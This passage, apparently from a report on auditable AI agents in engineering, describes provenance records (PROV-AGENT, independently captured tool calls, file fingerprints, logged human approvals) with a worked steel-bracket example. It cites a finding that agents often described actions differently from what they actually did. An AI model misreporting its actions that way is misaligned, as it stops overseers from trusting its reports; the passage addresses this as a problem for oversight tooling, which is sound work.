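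Souza and colleagues demonstrated PROV-AGENT on a workflow modelled on metal 3D printing. A physics simulation predicts how different settings would affect the next layer, and GPT-4o chooses which settings to use. Each choice influences later layers, so one mistake can spread through the whole part. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still in development. The demonstration shows that users can query the system to find, for example, which prompt led to a surprising decision, but Souza and colleagues did not test whether it helps reviewers find more errors.

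A record of an agent's actions is more trustworthy if the agent doesn't write it. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most common agent error was a mismatch between the action that the agent described and the one it carried out. PROV-AGENT avoids this problem by capturing tool calls as they happen. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) also records tool calls outside the agent's control, and notes which files each action read and wrote. It stores a fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if the contents do, so it can mark results as out of date.

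Human decisions belong in the record too. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) argues for recording who proposed, approved, rejected or corrected an action, and on what evidence. For the steel bracket with a 500-newton load, the record for a single value, the height of the bar, might look like this (the file names and details are invented):

| Step | What the record contains |
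|---|---|
| Source | bracket.pdf, revision B, page 1, side view, the label "10" |
| Reading | Height = 10 mm, with the model's name and version and the image it received |
| Review | An engineer compared the value with the drawing and approved it, with name and time |
| Input deck | bracket.inp, line 12, height = 10 mm, with the file's fingerprint |
| Run | Run 7, with the Abaqus version and a fingerprint of the results file |
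| Result | Peak stress = 200 MPa, with the name and version of the script that extracted it |
| Report | Page 3, "200 MPa", linked to run 7 |

If the agent had swapped the bar's width and height, the report would give 67 MPa, and the record would show a height of 30 mm with a link to the label "30". A reviewer who followed the link would see that the label marks the width. Without the link, they would have to search the whole drawing, and they might not think to check the height.

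The record also helps when the source changes. If revision C of the drawing increases the bar's height from 10 mm to 12 mm, a program can use the record to find every result based on the old height. At the new height, the stress would be 139 MPa, so the report's 200 MPa would be out of date even though the original run had no errors.
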